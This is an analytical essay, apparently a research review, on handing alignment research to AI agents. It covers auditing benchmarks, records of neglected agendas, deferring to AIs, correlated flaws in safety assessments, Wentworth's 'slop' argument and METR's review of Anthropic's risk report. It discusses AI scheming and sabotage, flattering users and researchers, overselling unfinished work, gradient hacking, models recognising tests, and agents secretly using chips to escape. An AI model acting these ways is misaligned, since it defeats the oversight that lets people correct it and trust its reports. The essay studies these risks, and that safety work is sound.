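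The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the test models. The best tool succeeded 86.6 percent of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from sample conversations and received the tougher training, nine of twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A lab that used only the easier models would have had its agents improve tools that fail on the harder ones. This supports Ngo's warning about bad metrics, although the researchers found the problem by measuring success on varied test models, as Marks had recommended.

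A second factual question is whether any of these test models resemble the systems people are most worried about. Ryan Greenblatt, who liked Marks's proposal, doubted in the same thread that they do. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so questioning them works well, but Greenblatt doesn't expect questioning to work on the most worrying future systems. In AuditBench, the best questioning tools beat the tools that read a model's internals. If Greenblatt is right, a lab that assigned agents by AuditBench score might neglect interpretability and regret it.

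Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that implanted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. The same caution applies to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). It reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs, which had not been trained to hide, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

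Researchers also disagree about how much small gains matter. Fabien Roger expected an auditing method to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never, so a tool that raised an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent would matter little. Some AuditBench results fit this pattern. Ordinary chat rarely exposed models that gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, while one tool exposed one such model in 15 of 16 runs and another in 14 of 16. Other results fall in between. A tool based on sparse autoencoders increased the number of runs in which the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16.

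Even a sound measurement needs interpreting. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated runs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, including too much role-playing. Agents told to lower the percentage might produce a model that role-plays less but is still just as willing to commit sabotage.

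Ngo's alternative to metrics is good judgment, which researchers can also test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were confident and fairly consistent. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Agents in August 2026 were therefore poor substitutes for the judgment Ngo wants scientists to rely on, but agreement among the experts was also far from perfect, even on pairs selected for consistent preferences.

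Marks suggested testing an auditing agent on a model that a company has already released, instead of one with implanted flaws. Researchers could then compare the agent's findings with the problems that users later discovered. One candidate is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. The comparison would cover only problems that somebody has noticed, so a model whose hidden aims nobody had detected would still pass.

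## Two views of how neglected agendas could survive

AI agents could later work on an agenda that labs neglect today. Nesov suggested that people could record it well enough for someone to eventually tell agents to continue it. Jurkovic hoped that agents would see its value for themselves.

### Unfinished research as instructions

Nesov thinks an agenda that people would need decades to finish can be worth working on even if AI will outpace human researchers within a few years, because an AI could finish it. People only need to understand the agenda well enough to direct an AI to it, and the better they understand it, the better their directions will be. Nesov thinks this argument matters most for agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control could plausibly be useful sooner.

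*Human Guided Agentic Research* describes a safety researcher at a lab who sits at an empty input box, about to start a swarm of agents on a new project. Suppose she types "work out what it means for an AI to have a goal." The agents must decide what counts as a goal, which earlier work is relevant and when they have found an answer. If she can attach forty pages of definitions, open problems and failed attempts, people have already made many of those decisions. This is why Nesov says that without unfinished agendas, people would have to rely more completely on the AI's judgment.

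The argument works even for someone who is certain that AI will take over research in two years. But it assumes that, for a time, AIs will be capable enough to do the research and still follow human directions. It also assumes that someone, whether a lab leader or an outsider with a subscription, will give them the agenda.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives a reason to think human directions will matter for a while. Africa argues that AI can help brainstorm ways to make a vague concern precise, but can't yet judge whether the precise version captures the original concern. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

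In mathematics, agents already need very little direction. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that even a rumor of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. A theorist with a neglected alignment agenda might welcome that attention. But much of agent foundations lacks both the agreed problem statements and the ways to check a proof that mathematical problems usually have.

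### What a usable record contains

A finished paper is often a poor record of the research, because researchers leave out most of what they tried. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers instead publish a package for AI agents. The package contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code, the raw results and a branching history of the project. Every claim comes with a statement of what would refute it. For each dead end, the history records the idea, how it failed and what the researchers learned.

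A record for agent foundations would have less code and more argument. Suppose a theorist is trying to define an agent. Her record might include:

- **A definition.** An agent is a system that steers its surroundings toward a small set of outcomes.
- **A failed attempt.** By this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is an agent.
- **The reason for abandoning a repair.** Requiring the system to have a memory excludes the ball, but it also excludes a simple thermostat, which she wants to keep.
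- **An open problem.** Find a condition that excludes the ball and keeps the thermostat.
- **A test of success.** The definition should also give sensible answers for a company, a bacterium and a chess program.

The reason for abandoning the repair may be the most useful entry, because an agent that knows the reason could decide that losing the thermostat is acceptable. If the agent knew only that the memory condition failed, it would avoid that condition.

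People rarely write such things down because it takes a lot of effort and nobody rewards them for it. *Symposium* (2026) suggests that agents could do it by publishing everything they try to a shared history, including negative results and preliminary findings with their caveats. That would help with future work, but not with what theorists have already worked out and never recorded. Wei Dai's list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, written partly for "future AI advisors," is a modest example of a person trying to write such things down. It organizes years of posts and comments by problem, so an agent would at least know where to start reading.

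Liu and colleagues tested whether such records help agents extend earlier work, using five automatically scored machine-learning engineering tasks. One agent got a record that included earlier agents' failures, while another got a conventional write-up and the same code. Each had up to eight hours and $50. The agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one, it settled on a good approach after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes to notice the same idea. On another task, the agent without the record tried a known dead end, gave up on it, and tried it again more than five hours later because it had forgotten the first attempt.

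However, the agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the other two, it stuck to a recorded design, while the agent without the record thought of compressing the inputs, which was not in the record. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Liu and colleagues repeated those two tasks with the older Sonnet 4.5, the record helped on both. A record may therefore be most useful to an agent that would struggle to find good ideas alone. But this was a small engineering experiment, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their format on theoretical fields.

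### Objections to Nesov's argument

Replying to Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher. He still thought short timelines make long-term research less useful, probably by a factor of ten, but did not explain where that number came from.

Even if the estimate of a tenfold loss is right, the loss matters only for some choices. Suppose a theoretical agenda would be worth 100 if people had decades and 10 if they had only a few years, while work on AI control would be worth 20 either way. Someone sure that time is short should choose control, but someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of having decades should choose theory, which is worth 55 on average. Control is worth more on average only if the chance of short timelines is above about 89 percent. The starting values are invented, and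 Charbel-Raphaël is highly skeptical that agent foundations is worth more than the alternatives in the first place.

The size of the loss depends on how human and AI research combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. In the additive model, people do some of the research and AI does the rest. If AI will do 1,000 researcher-years of work, five years of human work beforehand adds only half a percent. In the multiplicative model, people direct AI agents, and get more out of them the better they understand the subject. If those five years made people 10 percent better at directing the agents, they would add the equivalent of 100 researcher-years. The post includes a guess that understanding built today will be worth ten times as much in the final period before powerful AI. That guess is about as well supported as Charbel-Raphaël's factor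 of ten in the other direction.

The multiplicative model seems closer to the truth for agendas whose main difficulty is asking the right question. But it doesn't show that theorists should keep doing theory. One person who replied to the post argued that anyone who wants AI to solve a favorite problem should work on scalable oversight instead, because it would let people safely use stronger models on everyone's problems. They also doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold research back for long.

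People who work on theory could instead spend that time monitoring current models or working on policy. That is a real loss, but its size depends on who would switch. If infra-Bayesianism's three full-time researchers all moved to AI control, that field would gain three newcomers and infra-Bayesianism might end. The argument for switching is stronger for a student who hasn't specialized yet.

Charbel-Raphaël also worried that current theory points in the wrong direction, so that passing it on would entrench bad ideas. He suggested giving future AIs less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods and how to check results. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows a mild version of this problem, since a strong agent did worse by following its record. The score exposed that mistake, but agent foundations has no score, so ten thousand agents could develop a bad definition for a long time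 before anyone noticed. A lab could guard against this by giving the record to only half of its agents and comparing the two groups' results, provided someone can tell which group did better.

Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists favor Nesov's argument because it lets them carry on as before. That may be true of some of them, and it is a reason to discount their own estimates of how much their work will matter, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. One way to check is to look at what they do next, since someone who takes Nesov seriously should spend less time on the next theorem and more on writing down definitions, failures and reasons. Theorists could also give their notes to today's agents and see whether other experts prefer the results to what agents produce without the notes.

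A commenter called Mis-Understandings questioned whether what suits human researchers will suit AI researchers. AIs may do best with approaches that people would never think of. Some research may suit people better, such as work on hiding things from AIs, or anything that is hard to explain or judge, because people should trust an AI's good faith less than a human colleague's. David Manheim agreed, but thought such topics were worth studying with AI despite the higher bar.

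This is a serious problem for Nesov, because agent foundations is hard to explain and hard to judge. A record can still be useful, but the problem affects what should go into it. Mis-Understandings thought the most important things to prepare were a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work. By that standard, the test of success in the theorist's record matters more than another ten pages of definitions.

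### Agents that recognize an agenda themselves

Jurkovic saw "some hope" that agents would take up an unpopular agenda themselves, with or without asking lab leaders, but didn't explain how the agents would have better judgment than the people who trained them. People who can't recognize a good agenda may train AIs with the same weakness.

Josh Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, argues that this need not happen. Developers can reward agents for how they reach conclusions, such as whether they respond sensibly to evidence and identify important uncertainties, so human graders don't need to know the right answer. Clymer recommends that they grade questions they have no strong opinion about, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrollment, so that agents don't learn to agree with them.

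Developers would train several such agents under slightly different conditions and ask the whole group important questions. The agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate each question and give a combined answer. Like Carlsmith, Clymer would test this by holding back recent data. Agents trained only on data from 2020 or earlier should forecast later events better than people and rediscover key results, including results in alignment.

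Clymer sets two main conditions. The agents must not start out seriously misaligned, for example by scheming or caring only about human approval. They must also stay aligned as their work becomes too complex for people to grade, perhaps by monitoring one another and correcting problems early. Clymer accepts imperfect agents as long as they reach better conclusions than people would and report them about as honestly as top human experts.

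If all this works, agents could tell a lab that it has neglected the best agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for agent foundations, doubted that it would work. Commenting on Clymer's earlier post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, he imagined the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020 believing that human-level AI would arrive around 2050. In his example, the funder trains an AI only on its own writing, and its judges reward whoever tells them that the risk is even smaller than they think. He asked how that AI would ever learn to say that the 2050 forecast was groundless.

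Clymer first answered with a chain of simulations, in which an AI that can imitate a top researcher for three months helps build one that can do so for six months, and so on, with each step small enough for the previous AI to check. Another commenter objected that many copies working for three months often can't do what one mind does in six, and that the research organization Ought had tried roughly this without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best, and expected developers to train AIs on tasks with known answers instead. The AIs would still have to generalize from those tasks to choosing a research agenda.

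Clymer's proposed test doesn't quite cover that jump either. An agent that rediscovers the alignment results of 2020 to 2025 has shown it can find what the field went on to publish. To test whether it can recognize a neglected agenda, developers would need to give it ideas that most experts once dismissed, and see whether it picks out the ones that later proved right and rejects the rest.

### What deferring to AIs would require

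Redwood Research goes further than Clymer and considers leaving nearly everything to AIs, including strategy and the development of their successors. Redwood counts this among the main strategies for handling the risk from AI. It mostly discusses how to do this in a rush, but would much rather have more time, partly to prepare. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must pursue people's interests faithfully even on huge, open-ended tasks that nobody can check. They also need to be good at conceptual work that is confusing, at anticipating safety problems and at making decisions with little feedback. Wei Dai also lists philosophical competence as necessary for AI-assisted safety research.

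Redwood hopes the first AIs don't have to be perfect. If they are aligned and wise enough, they will make their successors more so, and people will end up with better AIs than they could have built themselves. Given a good start, Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks successfully above 90 percent, even with only about a month's lead over rivals. Much of the difficulty is getting that good start, and Redwood isn't certain that AIs would improve their successors in this way.

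For a neglected agenda, the most important detail is how good the AIs' judgment has to be. Redwood thinks reasoning as well as Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be enough, but these four disagree with one another a great deal. AIs that reasoned like Soares, who has led MIRI, would presumably assign far more agents to agent foundations than AIs that reasoned like Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic. So AIs could meet Redwood's standard and still pass over an agenda that deserved attention.

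Redwood proposes handling such disagreements by combining several ways of reasoning and pursuing many strategies in parallel. This could help neglected agendas a lot. If a lab with 10,000 agents gave a Soares-like view a weight of only 5 percent and divided its agents accordingly, 500 of them would still work on research that view favors. Redwood itself lists agent foundations among its more speculative ideas, followed by a question mark, and says little about agendas that AIs might invent.

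Leaders would also have to listen to the AIs. Redwood warns that AIs with good judgment would tell a company things it doesn't want to hear, especially that it has been reckless. The company might train this honesty out of them, or ignore their advice to slow down. A research director might also dislike hearing that the safety team has spent three years on the wrong agenda, though this is less embarrassing than being told the company has been reckless.

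Jurkovic's other possibility is that agents start on an agenda without asking. This fits Redwood's conditions only if people have already given them that freedom, because Redwood wants AIs that follow instructions and accept correction. To someone monitoring a lab's computers, an agent that secretly uses chips for infra-Bayesianism would look much like one that secretly uses them to escape. The lab would be right to stop the agent doing research even if its agenda were excellent.

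### When a written agenda matters most

Nesov's approach and independent discovery depend on opposite assumptions about AI judgment. Agents with weak judgment might be able to prove lemmas but unable to tell a promising definition from a useless one. They would never choose infra-Bayesianism on their own, but could make progress on it if they had a good written record of the agenda. Agents with excellent judgment might reconstruct the agenda from old forum posts, or reinvent it, and a careful record would save them little time. The more confident someone is that AIs will soon have excellent judgment, the less reason they have to write such a record.

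For now, Nesov's assumption looks closer to the truth. In their experiment, Baig, Joren and Benton found agents to be weak judges of safety proposals as recently as August 2026. Clymer and Redwood are writing about AIs that would do much better, and nobody knows how long those will take to build.

A record could still be useful after that, because people may have to decide whether to trust an AI's judgment before they can be sure it is good. Suppose a very capable AI advises a lab to drop agent foundations. The AI may have found a fatal flaw, or it may have learned its graders' dislike of abstract theory. People who understand the agenda could ask which definition fails and check the answer against what they already know. One reader of the post on additive and multiplicative research similarly found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer themselves.

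Theorists who follow Nesov's advice may also weaken a good test of AI judgment. Redwood points out that MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research nonprofit, have unpublished conceptual research that may resemble the hardest work people would want AIs to do. Developers could see whether an AI reproduces or improves on it. If the two organizations publish all of this research now to guide future agents, it will end up in training data and the test will be much less useful. They could instead publish the definitions and open problems and keep some of the answers private.

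## The view that handoff yields convincing but wrong research

An agenda could have thousands of agents, plenty of computing power and a steady flow of results, and still make no model safer because the results are wrong and nobody notices. It could even do harm if a lab relied on those results to release a dangerous model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that this could happen even if none of the agents is scheming.

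### From research to an overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a lab that uses each generation of agents to help align the next. The first agents, which are not scheming, do research on their successor. People and agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal argument, a risk report or just one person's judgment. If the estimated probability is high enough, the lab deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next generation.

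The plan could fail because the first agents are scheming after all and sabotage the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the successor, though in that case people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue as follows:

1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment that shows low risk and is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are about right.
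2. Producing one involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much these reveal about the real thing. Somebody also has to judge what all the results show together.
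3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgment will make mistakes that people with the same flaws tend to miss.
4. The assessment can therefore look sound and be badly wrong, without anyone intending it.

Some fuzzy tasks are harmless because people judge them reliably. Few people could define what makes a picture show a bus, but almost everyone recognizes one. People are much less reliable at judging scientific ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes this way, because the first clear sign of a mistaken assessment might be a misaligned model already in use.

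This argument is too pessimistic about today's models, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It applies to models that could do irreversible damage before anyone withdrew them.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Human alignment research has undetected errors too, so the argument needs reasons to expect AI research to be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

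One reason handoff could yield convincing but wrong research is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. If reviewers catch nine kinds of mistake and miss a tenth, training will tend to remove only the nine they catch. The research then looks better every year, but the remaining errors are the ones reviewers can't see.

Agents also make mistakes that human researchers are unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not think to check for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py" and leave the file name visible to the model taking the test. Models can also tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognize a test from wording that looks ordinary to a person.

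Errors in the research will probably be more correlated, since agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. There will also be far more research, and reviewers under pressure to get through thousands of studies will miss more mistakes, including complicated dependencies between studies. Aligning superintelligence might also require concepts that people can't understand, in which case they couldn't find an error however long they looked.

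Some evidence already supports the first of these reasons. Current models sometimes write convincing but false proofs, and they oversell unfinished work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that such behavior is more common, and easier to notice, when agents work on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. The worry about arguments that people can't follow applies to AIs that don't exist yet.

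A lab could also assign a hundred agents to repeat every important experiment, which human researchers rarely have time to do. That would catch coding errors and lucky results, but not an assumption that all hundred agents share.

Wei Dai thinks an AI's innocent mistakes could be more dangerous than its lack of effort. People can tell when an AI isn't really trying, because it happens on easy tasks too, and developers may fix it. An AI that tries hard but isn't good enough at the hardest alignment problems could produce wrong solutions that look right to both people and itself.

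### Ten studies with the same flaw

Even if every study states its own uncertainty honestly, a lab can misjudge the combined evidence. Suppose ten studies look for scheming in a new model and none finds any. Each has a 20 percent chance of missing scheming that is there. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases, but if one shared flaw causes all the errors, that rises to 20 percent of cases.

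How much this matters to the assessment depends on how likely scheming was before the studies. The table below assumes that this likelihood was 10 percent and that the studies never produce a false alarm.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all ten miss scheming | Chance of scheming after ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 88 million |
| 1 percent chance of a shared flaw, otherwise independent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 900 |
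| One shared flaw behind every error | 1 in 5 | 1 in 46 |

Even a small chance of a shared flaw makes the result far less reassuring. A lab that wrongly treated the studies as independent would be off by a factor of about 100,000 in the middle case.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model," roughly the idea that a language model learns to play many characters and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. If the idea is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. Other shared flaws could appear suddenly. If a new model learned gradient hacking, which means influencing its own training to protect its aims, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

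This gives labs a reason to support unfashionable agendas. If the ten studies share one flaw, adding another 990 of the same kind leaves the chance of missing scheming at 20 percent. Adding a single study from an unrelated agenda would cut it to 10 percent, even if that study missed scheming half the time. So a lab should sometimes prefer a mediocre method that fails for different reasons to more work with its best one. But somebody has to judge whether the reasons are different, because two agendas with different names may depend on the same assumption.

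Some remedies help only partly. A lab could ask an agent to select the few most important papers, but it would have to trust the agent's choices. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them alone. People could then read everything that matters. But if the original studies share a false assumption, the condensed ones will probably share it too.

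### Choosing what to study

Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. It means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

At first, people set the targets and the main directions, but agents still make many small choices. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. Later, agents propose new lines of research and new metrics, while people act more like a funding body that reads reports and awards grants. If an agent invents a metric with a hidden flaw, it will affect all later research that tries to improve the score.

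For neglected agendas, wrongly advising against the work may be a more serious mistake than wrongly recommending it. A wrong recommendation at least produces results that might expose the error, but if agents wrongly advise against infra-Bayesianism, there are no results to test that advice. Dropping agendas also narrows the remaining research, so its errors are more likely to be shared. A lab could reduce this risk by assigning some agents to agendas that its best models advise against, though it would still need a way to judge those agents' findings.

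### Wentworth's argument about slop

Wentworth, who advised theorists to pursue their agendas outside the labs, is much less optimistic about research inside them. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) describes what he considers the typical path to disaster. A lab builds an AI that can speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces slop, an answer that looks right but isn't. The team has worked only on current models and can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer on, so it misses the error and believes the problem is solved. The lab then goes ahead with the faulty solution.

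Asking the AI to criticize its own proposal might not help. Arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers are easier to find than a real solution, so the AI will probably find those first. It might also flatter the researchers by explaining why their favorite ideas will work. Even if the AI solves the problem, a large company might implement a simplified version that fails.

Wentworth concludes that AI control addresses a fairly small part of the danger, since an AI that isn't scheming can still produce slop. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits, but not a good reason to give control less than about 20 percent of safety research effort. Shlegeris also supports research on getting useful work out of AIs that aren't scheming, and wants people to study that problem separately. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that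 the two had identified their real disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

In another discussion, Wentworth argued that people could not safely hand over alignment research until they had solved the hardest part of it. They would need to be able to tell slop from good research, and to align the first AIs well enough that each more powerful generation, built by the one before, also stays aligned. Wentworth regards these two problems as the core of aligning superintelligence.

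Someone asked whether the same would be true of handing the work to aliens, or to another group of humans. Wentworth answered that handing it to aliens would be fatal because of slop, and that with humans it would depend on the details. His answer about humans implies that people can sometimes delegate research without first solving the problem of slop in general, presumably because they know a good deal about how other people think and where they go wrong. Whether this extends to AI agents depends on how much they resemble human colleagues. They learn from human writing, which makes them more familiar than aliens, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make some mistakes unlike any a human colleague would make.

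### What experiments can correct

Carlsmith is more hopeful about fields where people can use experiments or proofs, because those fields have a good record of self-correction. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay offered an explanation. In any science, some people work out the truth early from indirect evidence, and they can keep collecting evidence until the others have to concede, as happened in geology with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others who agree.

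Wentworth thinks this underestimates how much experimental science depends on noticing false assumptions. He looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed after release, and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments wouldn't have resolved the conflict, because both gave consistent results. His explanation was that one experiment had measured how long the chemicals take to clear the gap between nerve cells. That apparently happens sooner than reabsorption, but someone had assumed that the two take the same time. Wentworth expects some alignment experiments to contain mistakes like this.

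Carlsmith agreed that scientists need this kind of thinking, but said that people can probably test such an explanation once an AI suggests it. Wentworth answered that this works only when the AI finds something. People can usually check a report that a paper is missing an important idea, but if the AI reports that the paper looks fine, they can't tell whether it has overlooked something.

That is a good objection, but it applies to every science. Carlsmith asked why alignment should be harder than other fields, where companies will pay to solve the same problem. Another commenter had suggested that people can ultimately judge capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, by revenue or chip production, and can recover if it fails, whereas they have to judge alignment research by their own fallible opinions. Carlsmith thought it very possible that AI would automate capabilities research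 more easily than alignment research, and said this was one reason he wanted ways to slow capabilities research down.

Carlsmith's other hope is to train agents on work that people can check, then test whether they do equally well on harder work. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as one of the two leading approaches, along with scalable oversight, but give an example of how it could go wrong. A lab wants agents that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, so it trains them to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agents learn to predict the results of bad tests. Debate, a form of scalable oversight, breaks a claim into smaller steps that a judge can check, but existing versions have no good way of combining uncertain results that share flaws.

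Researchers could test how serious the problem is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, then comparing the agents' continuation with what the original researchers did. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team searches for them with AI help. Researchers could learn from the missed errors which kinds of review to distrust.

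The first AIs that people rely on may not need such thorough checks. Carlsmith thinks ordinary empirical work might be enough for an alignment MVP, whereas a superintelligence would be more likely to scheme, better at defeating tests and harder for people to supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues would presumably accept that the first step is the easiest, but their plan has many steps. If each generation's assessment had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such error in ten assessments would be about 40 percent. That chance would be lower if better AIs also made better assessments, as Redwood hopes.

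### METR's review of a real assessment

Labs already produce documents much like an overall safety assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of misalignment through eight main claims, one of which is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Its previous rating was "very low," according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report.

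The four kinds of evidence look varied but could share a flaw. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, the current models' good behavior in tests is weaker evidence, and so is some of the experience with earlier models. Test recognition was METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage in March. The August report includes a review by Claude, which might well have the same blind spots as the Claude models it was assessing.

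In October, METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

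The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's previous risk report. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

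These reviews partly support both sides. Outside readers found real weaknesses in an assessment, as Carlsmith would hope. But Anthropic's conclusions seem to have been right for reasons it didn't emphasize, and one of these, the models' limited capability, will stop applying as models improve. A lab also can't treat the low risk as evidence that its current alignment agendas are working, since METR attributed little of the low risk to them.

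Better access may not settle such questions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. When METR later studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, it saw much more confidential evidence. Much of that evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about what it showed overall.

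## Who controls the strongest models and computing power

Wentworth's advice to pursue an agenda outside the labs works only if outsiders can get strong models and afford enough time on them. In 2026, two leading labs held models back from the public, which tested the first condition.

### Models that labs held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic did not plan to release it generally. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes, the company first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Willison, who was not among the chosen users, thought the security risks were credible and accepted the delay.

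Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and later added about 150 more. It chose them for their part in cybersecurity, so an alignment theorist could not get access by having a good research agenda and being willing to pay.

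After a two-month wait, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, on June 9 (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days later it disabled Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for every customer, because the US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so working at the lab didn't guarantee access. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide on July 1 (Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The general public could therefore use a model of this class for about three days between early April and the end of June.

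In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners at first. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* explains that the government had asked for this and that OpenAI expected a general release within weeks. OpenAI objected to making this the normal process, arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Fortune (2026) reports that a presidential order that June told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies would give the government new models up to 30 days before wider release. A 30-day delay would matter little to someone working on a theory of agency.

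These restrictions depended on more than how dangerous the models were. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It released GPT-6 Astra in September even though that model did reach the threshold.

By late 2026 Anthropic was selling one model in two forms. It offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted security and life sciences organizations, while anyone can pay for Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent, so most alignment researchers lose little by using the public version. AI control researchers may lose more, because their sabotage tests can look like hacking. Anthropic has verification programs for security teams and life scientists who need fewer restrictions, but its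 product pages mention none for alignment researchers.

### How the 2025 predictions have done

Labs have kept selling models close to the best, as Wentworth predicted, and they now sell research agents too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can run machine-learning experiments in a loop, improve a metric with little prompting, and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. Outsiders can buy much the same kind of workforce that labs use to train known failures out of their models.

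Ruthenis was right about vetting and about the danger that labs would withdraw models together. The two June restrictions came within weeks of each other because both companies answer to the same government. In 2025 Ruthenis had also wondered whether some giant corporations already had secret early access to the best models. A year later, Anthropic was openly giving such corporations early access to its best models.

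Ruthenis has been wrong about price so far. Citing rumors of models at $20,000 a month, Ruthenis suggested that only large, wealthy customers would be able to afford them. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2, a stronger model, costs $8 and $40, about two-thirds less.

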